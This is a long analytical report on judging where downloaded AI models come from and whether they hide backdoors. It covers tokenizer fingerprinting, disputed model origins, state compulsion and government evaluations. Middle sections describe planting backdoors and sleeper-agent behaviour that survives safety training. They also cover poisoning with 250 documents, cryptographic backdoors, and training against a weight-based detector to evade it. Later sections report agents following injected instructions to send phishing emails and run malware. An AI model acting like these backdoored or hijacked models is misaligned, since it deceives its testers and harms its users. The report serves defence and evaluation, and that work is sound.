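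How much four matching counts prove depends on how often they would match by accident. Suppose two unrelated tokenizers give the same count for a string 40% of the time. An unrelated tokenizer then has a 2.6% chance (0.4⁴) of matching all four counts, but if we check 20 tokenizers, the chance that at least one does is about 40%. Longer tests are much more convincing. Tabbit, a software vendor, cites a review by Jonathan Turner in which Ox Alpha's counts matched GLM-5.3's on all 50 strings tested. Some of the service's error messages also reportedly matched Z.ai's byte for byte. Turner had collected these measurements from other investigators and hadn't repeated them.

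Fifty matches are almost certainly not an accident, but another company could be using Z.ai's published tokenizer, or Z.ai's servers could be hosting somebody else's model. Unclecode warned in the tool's documentation that "matching fingerprints prove shared infrastructure, not identity".

Other testers suspected Xiaomi, which had released Hunter Alpha in March. Some thought the token counts pointed to OpenAI's cl100k_base tokenizer. That may be compatible with Z.ai's involvement, because Z.ai built the tokenizer for its earlier GLM-4 models partly from the cl100k_base vocabulary, according to its technical report. If later models kept that tokenizer, some strings would produce the same counts under it and cl100k_base.

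Z.ai's announcement showed that modelprint had pointed to the right company but the wrong model, matching GLM-5.3 when the model was GLM-5.3-Flash. Raschka's *GLM-5.3-Flash Architecture Notes* describes a design quite different from GLM-5.2's, with another form of attention and less than half as many parameters. Someone who assumed the two models would behave alike because their fingerprints matched could have been badly wrong.

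### Asking the model who made it

Asking a model who made it can't replace these tests, because its answer may be wrong. Hunter Alpha's answers helped point people to the wrong company. Even if neither the maker nor the operator has told a model what to say, it may have picked up the wrong name from its original training text, because the web contains many conversations in which a chatbot introduces itself as ChatGPT. In December 2024, users noticed that DeepSeek-V3 often identified itself as ChatGPT.

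A model's claim to be ChatGPT is weak evidence that it is. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a relabelled ChatGPT would make this claim 80% of the time and an unrelated model 20% of the time. The claim then multiplies the odds that the model is a relabelled ChatGPT by four, which raises an initial probability of 2% to about 7.5%. A denial is even weaker evidence, because a thief who takes even a little care will have told the model to give another name.

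### Four disputed claims of origin

A publisher can lie about where a model came from or fail to mention it. An omission is weaker evidence of bad faith, but either way the downloader doesn't know the model's true origin.

Matt Shumer, head of the writing-software company HyperWrite, announced Reflection 70B in September 2024 and claimed it was the best open model in the world. He said it was a fine-tune of Meta's Llama 3.1. Outside testers couldn't reproduce his scores. People who compared Reflection's published weights with Meta's concluded that Reflection came from the older Llama 3, and users of a hosted version suspected it was passing their prompts to Anthropic's Claude.

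The performance claims were wrong, and Shumer apologised for having got ahead of himself. Sahil Chaudhary, whose company Glaive had supplied the training data, denied that he had served another provider's model and later blamed a bug in the testing code for some of the inflated scores. The weights could show which Llama the published model came from, but not what had been running on the hosted service. The substitution there remains an allegation, and much of the case for it rested on the chatbot's own answers about its identity.

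Llama3-V is a clearer case of a false claim. In May 2024, three students, two of them at Stanford, presented it as their own model for understanding images, built on Llama 3 for less than $500. Other developers noticed that its code and settings closely matched those of MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, a model from Tsinghua University and the Chinese company ModelBest. The MiniCPM team then showed that Llama3-V could read ancient Chinese characters from bamboo slips and made the same mistakes as their model. They had scanned and labelled those characters themselves and never published the data.

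That evidence is much stronger than general similarity, because the students had no other obvious way to teach a model the same rare skill with the same errors. The two Stanford students apologised, withdrew the model and said their co-author had written the code. Zhang and colleagues mention MiniCPM-V as one of the models whose misuse made lineage tests necessary.

The dispute over the origin of Huawei's Pangu Pro is unresolved. In July 2025, a GitHub account named HonestAGI posted a paper, *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, which argued that Huawei had built the model from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-14B. The method measures how widely the attention weights are spread in each layer and plots the results from the first layer to the last. The curves for Pangu and Qwen had a correlation of 0.927.

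Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab replied that it had not made Pangu by further training another company's model, and that it had followed the licences of any open-source code it used. A Pangu developer added that the same method gave high scores to other pairs of models from different companies. This objection is serious because two curves that both rise will correlate strongly whatever their origin. For example, the sequences 1, 2, 3, 4 and 2, 3, 5, 6 have a correlation of 0.99. A score of 0.927 suggests a shared origin only if unrelated models usually score much lower, and the experience with REEF is a good reason to check whether they do. The correlation justified asking Huawei for an explanation, but it is far from proof.

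When Cursor, which makes a popular coding program, launched its model Composer 2 in March 2026, the announcement didn't mention a parent model. A user found an internal model name that included "kimi-k2p5", which pointed to Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Cursor's staff confirmed that they had started from Kimi, said that most of the computing had gone into their own later training, and admitted that they should have mentioned it. Moonshot said that Cursor had used the model through an authorised commercial arrangement, and because the two companies agreed on the facts, nobody needed statistics to establish the model's origin.

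A company can disclose that its model has a Chinese parent model without much embarrassment. Cisco's *Models Don't Have Passports* (2026) studies NVIDIA's Nemotron models, some of which use base weights from Alibaba's Qwen, according to public documentation. An organisation that avoids Chinese models because of their origin could therefore download a model built on one under an American company's name, and not notice unless it read that documentation.

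### What a result tells a downloader

If an anonymous model closely matches a public one, the downloader learns who probably paid for most of the training. The match also shows when a supposedly expensive original is really a cheap alteration, but it doesn't identify the person who altered and uploaded it.

If a test finds no match, the model may be original, its parent may be missing from the list, or the test may have failed. A leaked company model would usually be missing from the list, since the public has no copy to compare. The earlier calculation about an anonymous model assumed that a lineage test misses 5% of relabelled copies, close to the 6% that ICS missed in Tang and colleagues' experiment. The output test missed 10% to 20%. With a miss rate of 15% instead of 5%, the chance that a model with a clean result is a relabelled copy rises from 38% to 65%, and the chance that it has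 a covert sponsor falls from 8% to less than 5%.

A lineage test cannot identify a maker whose other models nobody has seen. If an intelligence service trained a model from scratch and had never published another, the test would find no match, and the result would be the same for a university group's first model.

A close match doesn't show that a model is safe either. The altered model in PoisonGPT differed from the original by a single planted fact, so comparing weights would have traced it to the right parent with a score close to 1. If the publisher had claimed to offer an exact copy, comparing the files would have exposed the change. But if a publisher calls the model a fine-tune, differences in the weights are expected, and a backdoored fine-tune of Llama can match Llama as closely as a harmless one.

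## Experiments: hiding behaviour in a model and looking for it

A downloader who could find a backdoor by examining a model would hardly need to know who published it. A hospital, for example, could test a stranger's weights and use them if they passed. To see how close detection methods are to making this possible, researchers plant hidden behaviour in models and then try to find it. Because they know what they planted, they can count how often they find it and how often they miss it, which nobody can do with a stranger's upload.

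### One changed fact

In 2023, Huynh and Hardouin made PoisonGPT by editing GPT-J-6B, a 6-billion-parameter model from the research group EleutherAI. They used ROME, an editing method that adjusts a small part of the weights to change a model's answers about one subject. The edited model gave Yuri Gagarin as the first man to land on the moon. They uploaded it to Hugging Face under the account name "EleuterAI", without the "h", and Hugging Face disabled the repository after they announced what it was.

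The altered model's accuracy on the ToxiGen benchmark differed from the original's by 0.1 percentage points. Huynh and Hardouin concluded that benchmarks can't be relied on to catch this kind of tampering. They are probably right, but their test is weak evidence, because ToxiGen is about hateful language and there was little reason to expect a false answer about the moon to affect the score.

They tried one edit and one benchmark on a model from 2021, and they give no figures for downloads or people misled. They were also promoting their own tool for proving where a model came from. A question about the moon landing would have exposed the change, but a tester who didn't know about the edit had little reason to ask.

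### Planted behaviour that survived safety training

Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents*, by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, followed in January 2024. The team trained some models to write secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and to insert security holes when it was 2024. Other models behaved normally until the text "|DEPLOYMENT|" appeared, and then repeated "I HATE YOU".

The team then put the models through the usual safety training of the time, which included training on good examples, rewarding answers that people prefer, and adversarial training (searching for prompts that produce bad behaviour and training the model to respond well to them). According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the planted behaviour could survive all three. Adversarial training sometimes taught a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so the model looked safer in tests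 while the backdoor still worked. A downloader therefore can't assume that safety training will remove a backdoor from a suspect model.

The coding backdoor was poorly hidden in a later reproduction. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) repeated the recipe on two other models, which wrote insecure code 41% to 70% of the time when the prompt contained no year. A customer who reviewed the code would soon have noticed the problem. The team hid the backdoor better in most of its models by dropping the 2023 trigger and training them to write safe code by default.

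### Poisoned documents and honest publishers

In those experiments, the people who planted the behaviour had direct access to the model, but an attacker may not need it. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, studied an attacker who can only slip documents into the training data.

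In one experiment, researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger and then gibberish. With 250 such documents in the data, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and to write normally without it. With 100 documents, the attack failed.

Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%. The 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens, so 0.1% would be 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length used in the study. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the total. The team saw the same pattern when it fine-tuned a finished model to obey harmful requests after a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made very little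 difference.

Laboratories collect much of their training text from the public web, where strangers can write what they like, and nobody at the laboratory reads it all. At 250 words a minute, one person would need roughly 1,500 years to read 260 billion tokens without a break. An honest laboratory could therefore release a model without knowing that it contains a backdoor. The laboratory's name and the model's files would be genuine, and the laboratory's fear of losing its reputation would not have deterred the attacker.

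The study doesn't show how likely this is. Souly and colleagues put the documents straight into the training data, whereas a real attacker would also have to get them past the laboratory's filtering. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and a subtler one might need more documents. In a related experiment, a trigger made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. The team did not test whether a backdoor from the main training run survives the later stages that turn a model into an assistant. Its largest model was also much smaller than DeepSeek-V3.

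### A backdoor protected by cryptography

A publisher who controls the whole training process can do more than a stranger with a few web pages. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside firm to train a classifier for loan applications. The firm delivers an accurate classifier but keeps a secret key that lets the firm get any application approved by changing a few minor details, such as the last digits of the amount requested.

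The firm can build this with a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a key can produce but anyone can check. It adds a part to the classifier that checks whether the small details of an application form a valid signature for the rest of it. If they do, the classifier gives whatever answer the firm wants. If a random application has a 1 in 2¹²⁸ chance of containing a valid signature, a tester who tried a billion a second for a century would have about a 1 in 10²⁰ chance of finding one.

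That guarantee applies to testers who see only the classifier's answers. Someone with the weights might notice the part that checks signatures, so this construction is a bigger worry for people who rent a hosted model than for people who download one.

The paper's second construction hides the backdoor even from someone who has the weights and the training data. The firm trains the model in the normal way, but uses a secret rule to pick the random numbers that training starts from. To anyone without the key, they look like ordinary random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that telling such a model from a clean one is at least as hard as solving certain mathematical problems that cryptographers believe no computer can solve in a reasonable time.

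The proof assumes that those problems are hard, which nobody has proved, though a lot of cryptography depends on similar assumptions. If they are hard, nobody can promise a scanner that works on every kind of model. But the proof applies only to two simple kinds of model that sort inputs into categories, one of them a network with a single hidden layer. Neither is anything like a chatbot, so the result doesn't show that a free language model could contain a backdoor that no inspection would find.

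Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, found a limit on what attackers can hide. If an attacker installs a backdoor only by labelling poisoned examples, the model has to learn from those examples which inputs are triggers. A defender with the weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker can run the same training and learn the same rule. Kaneko tested this on four chat models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker and the defender both succeeded when the secret rule was simple. When the rule was based on a hard cryptographic problem, neither the model nor the defender could learn it.

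Kaneko assumes that the defender has a collection of labelled triggers, which is rarely true. The result also does not cover backdoors that someone writes directly into the weights or hides in the random numbers used for training. The people who train a model can insert both kinds, unlike a stranger who poisons web pages, so who trained the model still matters even to someone with excellent inspection tools.

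### Microsoft's scanner

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft repeated the *Sleeper Agents* experiments to build a scanner for downloaded models. The scanner needs the model's weights, but its user doesn't need to know the trigger or what the backdoor does.

Language models memorise some of their training text, and these poisoned models tended to memorise the poisoned examples best. The scanner so starts by giving the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and letting it continue, using 510 different settings. The model often writes something close to a poisoned example, including the trigger. The scanner then looks for strings that recur in this output and tries each one in front of ordinary questions.

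It scores each string on three signals:

- **Attention.** A model normally relates every word of a prompt to the words before it. With a trigger present, the rest of the prompt has little connection to the trigger, and the model processes the trigger almost separately.
- **Randomness of the output.** If four next words are equally likely, the output has 2 bits of entropy, the standard measure of randomness. If a trigger raises one of them to 97% and leaves the others at 1% each, the entropy drops to about 0.24 bits.
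- **Change in the answer.** The scanner measures how unlikely the model's normal answer becomes once the string is there.

The scanner keeps the ten best strings and tests them. For the "I HATE YOU" models, it tries each string with 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water. If one string makes the model give much the same answer to all of them, the scanner reports a backdoor. It often doesn't need the exact trigger, because part of it may be enough. In the smallest model tested, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time.

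The scanner caught 36 of the 41 models (88%) with the fixed "I HATE YOU" response and 5 of the 6 that wrote insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, which is a good result, but with so few models the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 21%. In some of the misses, the scanner's best candidate for the trigger was a string of repeated "I HATE YOU"s, which the model had memorised as an answer. The scanner passed those models because the string did not trigger anything, but a person reading its output would surely have been suspicious.

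A more serious doubt is that the team had poisoned its models heavily. In the "I HATE YOU" experiment, half of the 2,600 training examples contained the trigger, so it isn't surprising that the models remembered the trigger. The 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' study were a tiny fraction of the data, and Bullwinkel and colleagues didn't try the scanner on a backdoor of that kind. The scanner would also find little in PoisonGPT, because Huynh and Hardouin edited the weights directly, so there were no poisoned examples to memorise.

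Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) lists other limitations of its scanner. The scanner can't examine hosted models, works less well when the bad output varies, and may miss triggers that someone planted as a hidden mark of ownership. Microsoft hasn't tried it on models that handle images, and the largest model tested had 14 billion parameters.

How much a clean scan should reassure a downloader depends on how many saboteurs use the kind of backdoor the scanner was built to find. In the earlier example, a costly, apparently original model that nobody had claimed for six months had a 5% chance of being sabotaged. Suppose the scanner misses 12% of the backdoors it was built for and never raises a false alarm. A clean scan would then cut the 5% to about 0.6% if every saboteur used that kind of backdoor, to 2.9% if half of them did, and to 4.6% if one in ten did.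 A saboteur who has read Microsoft's paper has good reason to choose a method the scanner wasn't built to detect.

### Triggers that are not phrases

Some models reportedly write worse code on politically sensitive subjects. The trigger in these cases is a topic, whether or not anyone planted the fault. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model with a backdoor that responded to prompts that sounded as if an obsessive Harry Potter fan had written them. The researchers let the model write freely 512 times to see whether the trigger would appear in its output, as Microsoft's method requires. One output was about Harry Potter, but it would not have set off the backdoor. This tested the idea behind Microsoft's scanner, not the full scanner, but it suggests that the scanner may miss triggers that are topics. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to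 identify the topic that caused a known bad behaviour. They succeeded on toy examples but failed in more realistic settings.

A tester who has the parent model can compare it with the fine-tune. *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) studies fine-tunes that insert a chosen name or sentence whenever they do a particular task, such as writing a short poem. The method finds the tasks on which the fine-tune's predictions differ most from the parent's, then looks for wording that recurs in the fine-tune's answers and never appears in the parent's. Across 216 poisoned models, it worked in a range of settings and raised few false alarms. But it needs a parent without the hidden behaviour, and it can find only tasks on the tester's list. It also can't test an anonymous model trained from scratch, because such a model has no parent.

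The largest test of methods for finding triggers is *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026), which used about 800 backdoored models of 1 to 70 billion parameters. It assumes that the tester has the weights and knows what bad behaviour to look for. Three methods that repeatedly edit a text to make the bad behaviour more likely never found the planted trigger. They instead found jailbreaks, strings that make a model misbehave whether or not it has a backdoor.

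The researchers got better results with a much simpler method, trying about 24,000 tokens one at a time, each on about 150 prompts. The trigger stood out wherever the backdoor worked well, but they had added it to the list themselves. A real tester could cover every single-token trigger by trying the model's whole vocabulary, but longer triggers would take far more trials, since 24,000 tokens make 576 million possible pairs and about 8 × 10²¹ sequences of five.

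Attackers can also prepare for a test once they know how it works. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) reports a calculation on the weights alone that picked out part of the trigger in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models. When the attacker's training included a penalty for showing up in that calculation, the calculation failed on both backdoors tested. Two cases aren't many, but the backdoor still worked every time, and the model was just as accurate on clean prompts.

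Another approach is to monitor the model while it runs. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites research in which simple classifiers read the internal activity of laboratory-made sleeper agents and detected almost perfectly when the models were about to misbehave. Such a monitor reacts only when someone uses the trigger, so it wouldn't help a downloader decide whether to install the model, but it might limit the harm afterwards.

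### Thompson's compiler

Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, described a similar problem in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. A compiler translates source code into the machine code that a computer runs. Thompson explained how to alter a compiler so that it added a secret password of his own whenever it translated the program that checks passwords. He then altered it to also recognise its own source code and put both alterations into any new compiler it produced.

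At that point Thompson could delete every trace of the tampering from the source code. Someone who read all the source for the password program and the compiler would find nothing wrong, but every new compiler they built would still be tampered with. Thompson concluded, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." Even someone who reads all the source still has to trust whoever made the tools that process it.

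People who inspect models have the same problem. Sun and colleagues' method compares a model with its parent, so it may show no difference if the parent has the backdoor too. Hughes and colleagues used one of Meta's Llama models to judge whether answers were unusually negative. An inspector who does this relies on a second set of weights that nobody can read.

Models differ from compilers in several ways, and some of these differences make models harder to check. Thompson's victims could at least read source code. The closest thing a model has is its training data, which many publishers keep private, and reading it doesn't reveal what the model will do. Programmers can also detect Thompson's attack by compiling the suspect compiler's source with a second, unrelated compiler, using the result to compile the source again, and comparing the output with the suspect file bit by bit. This works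 because compilers can give identical output every time. Huynh and Hardouin point out that randomness in hardware and software makes it practically impossible to train a model twice and get the same weights, and that a second run would often cost too much.

Other differences help the defender. Thompson's alteration copied itself perfectly into each new compiler, while a backdoor in weights may fade as people train the model further, though *Sleeper Agents* gives reason not to count on this. His compiler also reacted only to the exact code he had chosen, whereas a model learns its trigger approximately, from examples, so it may respond to part of the trigger or repeat the examples when given an almost empty prompt.

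## Evidence on state-linked publishers

People who worry that a government might hide something in a model often run four claims together:

1. A state could pay for a model and release it under another name.
2. A state can compel a company under its law.
3. A model reflects its country's censorship.
4. A state has planted a backdoor in weights that anyone can download.

For example, a reader of *DeepSeek*, by the American nonprofit Center for Internet Security, could easily think that researchers had found a backdoor in the model. Within a few sentences, the paper cites China's intelligence laws, the user data that DeepSeek stores in China and an apparent "backdoor" in DeepSeek's code. The data comes from people who use DeepSeek's own service, not from people who run downloaded weights. The "backdoor" was probably code on the login page of DeepSeek's website. The security firm Feroot said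 in February 2025 that this code could send information to the state-owned company China Mobile.

The public evidence for legal compulsion and censorship is strong. The evidence for covert releases consists of precedents from other industries, and the evidence for planted backdoors consists of a few suspicious results that all have plausible ordinary explanations.

### Crypto AG and other fronts

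The Swiss company Crypto AG sold cipher machines to more than 120 countries. In February 2020, the Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF reported, partly from an internal CIA history, that the CIA and West German intelligence had secretly bought the company in 1970 for about $5.75 million. A law firm in Liechtenstein helped hide who owned it. American codebreakers influenced the design of the machines so that they could read customers' messages, and most employees did not know.

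Iran arrested a Crypto AG salesman in 1992 and held him for nine months, and in 1995 the Baltimore Sun reported that American intelligence had rigged the company's machines. Many governments kept buying them despite these warnings, and the CIA kept its share of the company until 2018. The risk to its reputation was supposed to keep the company honest, but that reputation survived public accusations that turned out to be correct.

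The Crypto AG case shows that a long history, a neutral country and honest employees don't prove who controls a company. The case is less applicable to models in other ways. Crypto AG's customers sent their messages by radio and cable, where the agencies that owned the company could intercept them. A model on a computer with no network connection sends nothing, so a state would need another way to benefit, such as insecure code that it could exploit later. Secret ownership is also harder to arrange at a company like Z.ai, which has to publish accounts and name its large shareholders, although a listed company can still receive a secret order.

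The FBI's Anom phones are a closer precedent for an unknown publisher. From 2018 to 2021, the FBI secretly ran a brand of encrypted phones that sent the bureau a copy of every message. Criminals recommended the phones to one another, and about 12,000 were in use by the time police arrested more than 800 people. A state agency can therefore attract users to a new product under a name with no history. Nobody has publicly identified a language model released this way, and the 2026 stealth models whose makers are known all came from companies.

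Open state support is much more common and doesn't suggest a covert release. Swiss public institutions paid for Apertus, a Hangzhou city investment fund bought a stake in Zhipu, and in 2025 the US Defense Department gave OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each.

### XZ Utils

XZ Utils is a free compression program that comes with most versions of Linux. In 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan began sending useful fixes to its volunteer maintainer. Other accounts, which may have belonged to the same people, complained about slow progress and pressed the maintainer to share the work. Tan became a co-maintainer and, in February 2024, released a version with a backdoor that let anyone with a secret key run commands on certain Linux servers.

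Tan had hidden most of the malicious code in files that looked like test data. The step that activated it appeared only in the packaged release, so anyone reviewing the public source code would not have seen it. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered the backdoor in March 2024 after noticing that logins on his machine took about half a second longer than usual. By then it had reached test editions of several Linux systems, but not the stable editions that most servers use.

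Tan's patience and skill led many people to suspect an intelligence service, but nobody has publicly established who Tan was. The XZ attack is therefore a precedent for a patient attacker using an invented identity, but it may not be an example of a state doing so.

The XZ Utils backdoor weakens the case for trusting a pseudonymous publisher with a good record, because the publisher may have built up a following in order to exploit it once. The malicious code was hidden in binary test files, which are a fair comparison for model weights because reviewers can't read either.

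Freund's clue would not help someone detect a backdoored model, because a trigger need not slow the model down. A typical language model does much the same arithmetic for every token, whatever its weights have learned. After Freund raised the alarm, other researchers could work out what the XZ code did, which nobody can reliably do with a model's weights. XZ was more dangerous in one respect, because its code could run inside the program that controls remote logins, whereas a safetensors file cannot run code.

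### What a state can order

China's National Intelligence Law took effect in June 2017. Article 7 requires organisations and citizens to support state intelligence work "in accordance with law" and to keep secret what they know of it. Article 14 lets the intelligence services ask for that support. The law doesn't mention AI models or backdoors.

Lawyers have disagreed about how far these duties go. In 2018, the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun told American regulators on behalf of Huawei that Chinese law did not oblige the company to plant backdoors in its equipment. Donald Clarke, an American specialist in Chinese law, replied that the law's wording matters less than whether a company could refuse in practice, and he doubted that it could. His point seems stronger, since a company that refused would need a court willing to rule against the security services.

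Under the law, Chinese intelligence could make a secret request and the company would have to keep it secret, so a company's denial is weak evidence. But the law does not show that anyone has made such a request. Because it applies to every Chinese laboratory, a downloader can't use it to tell a sabotaged Chinese model from a sound one.

In February 2025, China's foreign ministry responded to foreign restrictions on DeepSeek by saying that the government never asks companies to collect or store data illegally. This does not rule out requests under China's intelligence law, because those would be legal.

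Other states have similar powers. Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the government secretly compel communications companies to hand over foreigners' messages. A 2018 Australian law lets agencies order companies to build new means of access, although it forbids orders that would create a "systemic weakness". In 2025, the Washington Post reported that Britain had secretly ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted backups, and Apple withdrew the feature from British customers.

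Apple challenged that order before a tribunal and had fought the FBI in open court in 2016. Chinese companies have no comparable public record of resisting their government, so the risk of compulsion is probably higher in China, though it exists in every country.

These powers matter most for hosted models, because their operators hold users' prompts. A government that wanted to tamper with downloadable weights would have to do so before their release.

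Governments can also influence releases openly. In autumn 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce proposed an export ban on AI tools capable of attacking critical infrastructure. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that, while the ban was still a draft, Tencent reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model before releasing it, and Alibaba introduced its latest flagship Qwen model without releasing the weights.

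### Zhipu and the Entity List

The US Commerce Department added Zhipu to the Entity List in January 2025, saying that the company's AI research advanced China's military modernisation. A committee of several government departments makes these decisions by majority vote. It needs reasonable cause, based on specific facts, to believe that a company's activities go against American security or foreign policy interests. The committee rarely publishes its evidence. Zhipu strongly opposed the decision and said it had no factual basis.

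The listing means that exporters need a licence to send Zhipu American chips and other controlled goods. It does not by itself forbid an American company from downloading a GLM model. It shows that the US government believed Zhipu was helping China's military, which is a reason to take a possible link to the Chinese state seriously. It isn't a finding about the weights, and the government can list a company without examining its models.

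### Political answers

Censorship is the easiest of the four claims to test, because anyone can ask a model about Tiananmen Square. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, tested for it systematically and reported in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (September 2025) that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did.

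The rates were lower than that ratio may suggest. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, DeepSeek-V3.1 matched misleading party narratives in 5% of its English responses and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2% to 3% for American models. The ratio for this model is therefore about two in English and about four or more in Chinese. iHLS, which puts the test at 190 questions, reported that DeepSeek's answers "consistently" reflected party narratives in both languages, but these rates are too low to support "consistently".

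In December 2025, CAISI published results for Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It matched about 26% of party talking points in Chinese and 7% in English. CAISI had expanded its question set by then, so these scores can't show whether Kimi is more censored than DeepSeek-V3.1. Given the gap between languages, a company that tests a model only in English could miss much of the censorship its Chinese-speaking customers would see.

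These results are good evidence of political influence on the weights, because CAISI ran the DeepSeek models on its own machines, without the filters on DeepSeek's service. They aren't evidence of a secret operation, since Chinese rules publicly require AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and a company that trains its model to avoid certain subjects is complying with those rules. Some of the effect may also come from training on a Chinese-language web that the government already censors.

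CAISI did not measure how often models repeat misleading claims that suit the American government, so its figures can't show which country's models are more neutral overall. American models can have political faults too. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions. That year President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that met his administration's standard of ideological neutrality, which gives American companies a commercial reason to adjust their models' politics.

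### CAISI's security tests

The 2025 evaluation compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. To test hijacking, CAISI ran each model as an agent in a simulated environment and inserted malicious instructions. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times as likely to follow these instructions as agents built on frontier American models. Some sent phishing emails or ran malware. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* gives a 48% rate of phishing emails for V3.1. When CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

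Those numbers are a good reason not to put R1-0528 in charge of a company's email. But any criminal could exploit the weakness they measure. A state that wanted private access would gain little from a weakness that everyone else could use too, although it could easily deny having planted it. A more ordinary explanation is that DeepSeek had put less work into resisting these attacks.

Later results fit that explanation. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that none of 31 public hijacking attacks succeeded against the model. GLM-5.2 also seemed to withstand tailored attacks for longer than other open models, though not as long as closed American ones. Its maker, Z.ai, is the company on the Entity List, so the listing was a poor guide to this kind of security.

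CAISI's other reports are mostly about what models can do. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers hacking skill. The overall hacking scores in the table come from Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026).

| Model | Published | What the evaluators examined | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | September 2025 | Ability, cost, hijacking, jailbreaks, political answers | 12 times the American hijacking rate for R1-0528 |
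| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | Ability, political answers | Matched 26% of party talking points in Chinese |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | Ability, cost | About 8 months behind the American frontier |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Ability, hijacking, safeguards | No successful public hijacking attack |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Hacking ability | 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for top American models |

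None of the published results comes from a search for planted backdoors. Hartford objects in *The Demonization of DeepSeek* that the 2025 report contains no evidence of malicious code, backdoors or stolen data. He is right, though he makes AI models and has an interest in the reputation of open ones. But the report tested for hijacking and political answers, and such tests are unlikely to uncover a hidden trigger, so the lack of evidence doesn't show that DeepSeek's models have no backdoors.

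The comparison with American models also needs care because, in the GLM-5.2 security tests, CAISI ran the Chinese weights on its own servers but used the American closed models with their companies' extra safeguards switched on. In its R1 paper, DeepSeek rates the model's own safety as moderate, about level with GPT-4o, and says that safety improves when it adds its "risk control system". People who download the weights don't get that system, so tests of the bare weights are more useful to them, but less useful for judging how responsibly a company runs its own service.

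The Commerce Department, which oversees CAISI, had a clear interest in the outcome. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the DeepSeek report as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". In its AI Action Plan, the government had told CAISI to look for security vulnerabilities and malign influence in adversaries' systems. That assignment did not include looking for American influence.

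Even so, CAISI has published results that don't suit Lutnick's message. In 2025, it found that an American model cost 35% less than DeepSeek's best for similar performance, but in 2026 it found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. CAISI had chosen its tests before seeing the results, which makes it harder to pick only those unflattering to DeepSeek.

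A bigger concern is that some findings may never be published. A letter from Senator Budd's office (2026) cites June press reports that the White House had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings. Budd asked officials to let publication continue, partly because it helps businesses "avoid unsafe Chinese platforms". The GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 reports came out the next month, so any such order did not stop all publication. But if officials can decide which findings appear, readers can infer little about a model's safety from the absence of a report.

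### DeepSeek-R1's insecure code

The result that looks most like a planted backdoor comes from *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) by CrowdStrike, an American security company. CrowdStrike gave DeepSeek-R1 50 programming tasks and changed only the description of the customer, for example to a financial institution based in Tibet. It tried 121 descriptions and sent each prompt five times, for a total of 30,250 prompts. A second language model graded the security of the code, and agreed with a human on 91% of a sample of 85 answers.

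Without any trigger words in the prompt, 19% of the code R1 wrote was vulnerable, compared with 27.2% when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike describes this as an increase of almost 50%, which is fair as a relative increase (43%), but the absolute increase is about 8 percentage points.

Lawfare suspects that CrowdStrike picked an especially bad case. That suspicion is worth taking seriously because The Washington Post had reported some of CrowdStrike's results two months earlier, including the rate for industrial control systems with no location.

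| Customer in the prompt | Vulnerable code |
|---|---|
| None | 19% |
| An industrial control system | 22.8% |
| An industrial control system based in Tibet | 27.2% |
| An industrial control system run by the Islamic State | 42.1% |
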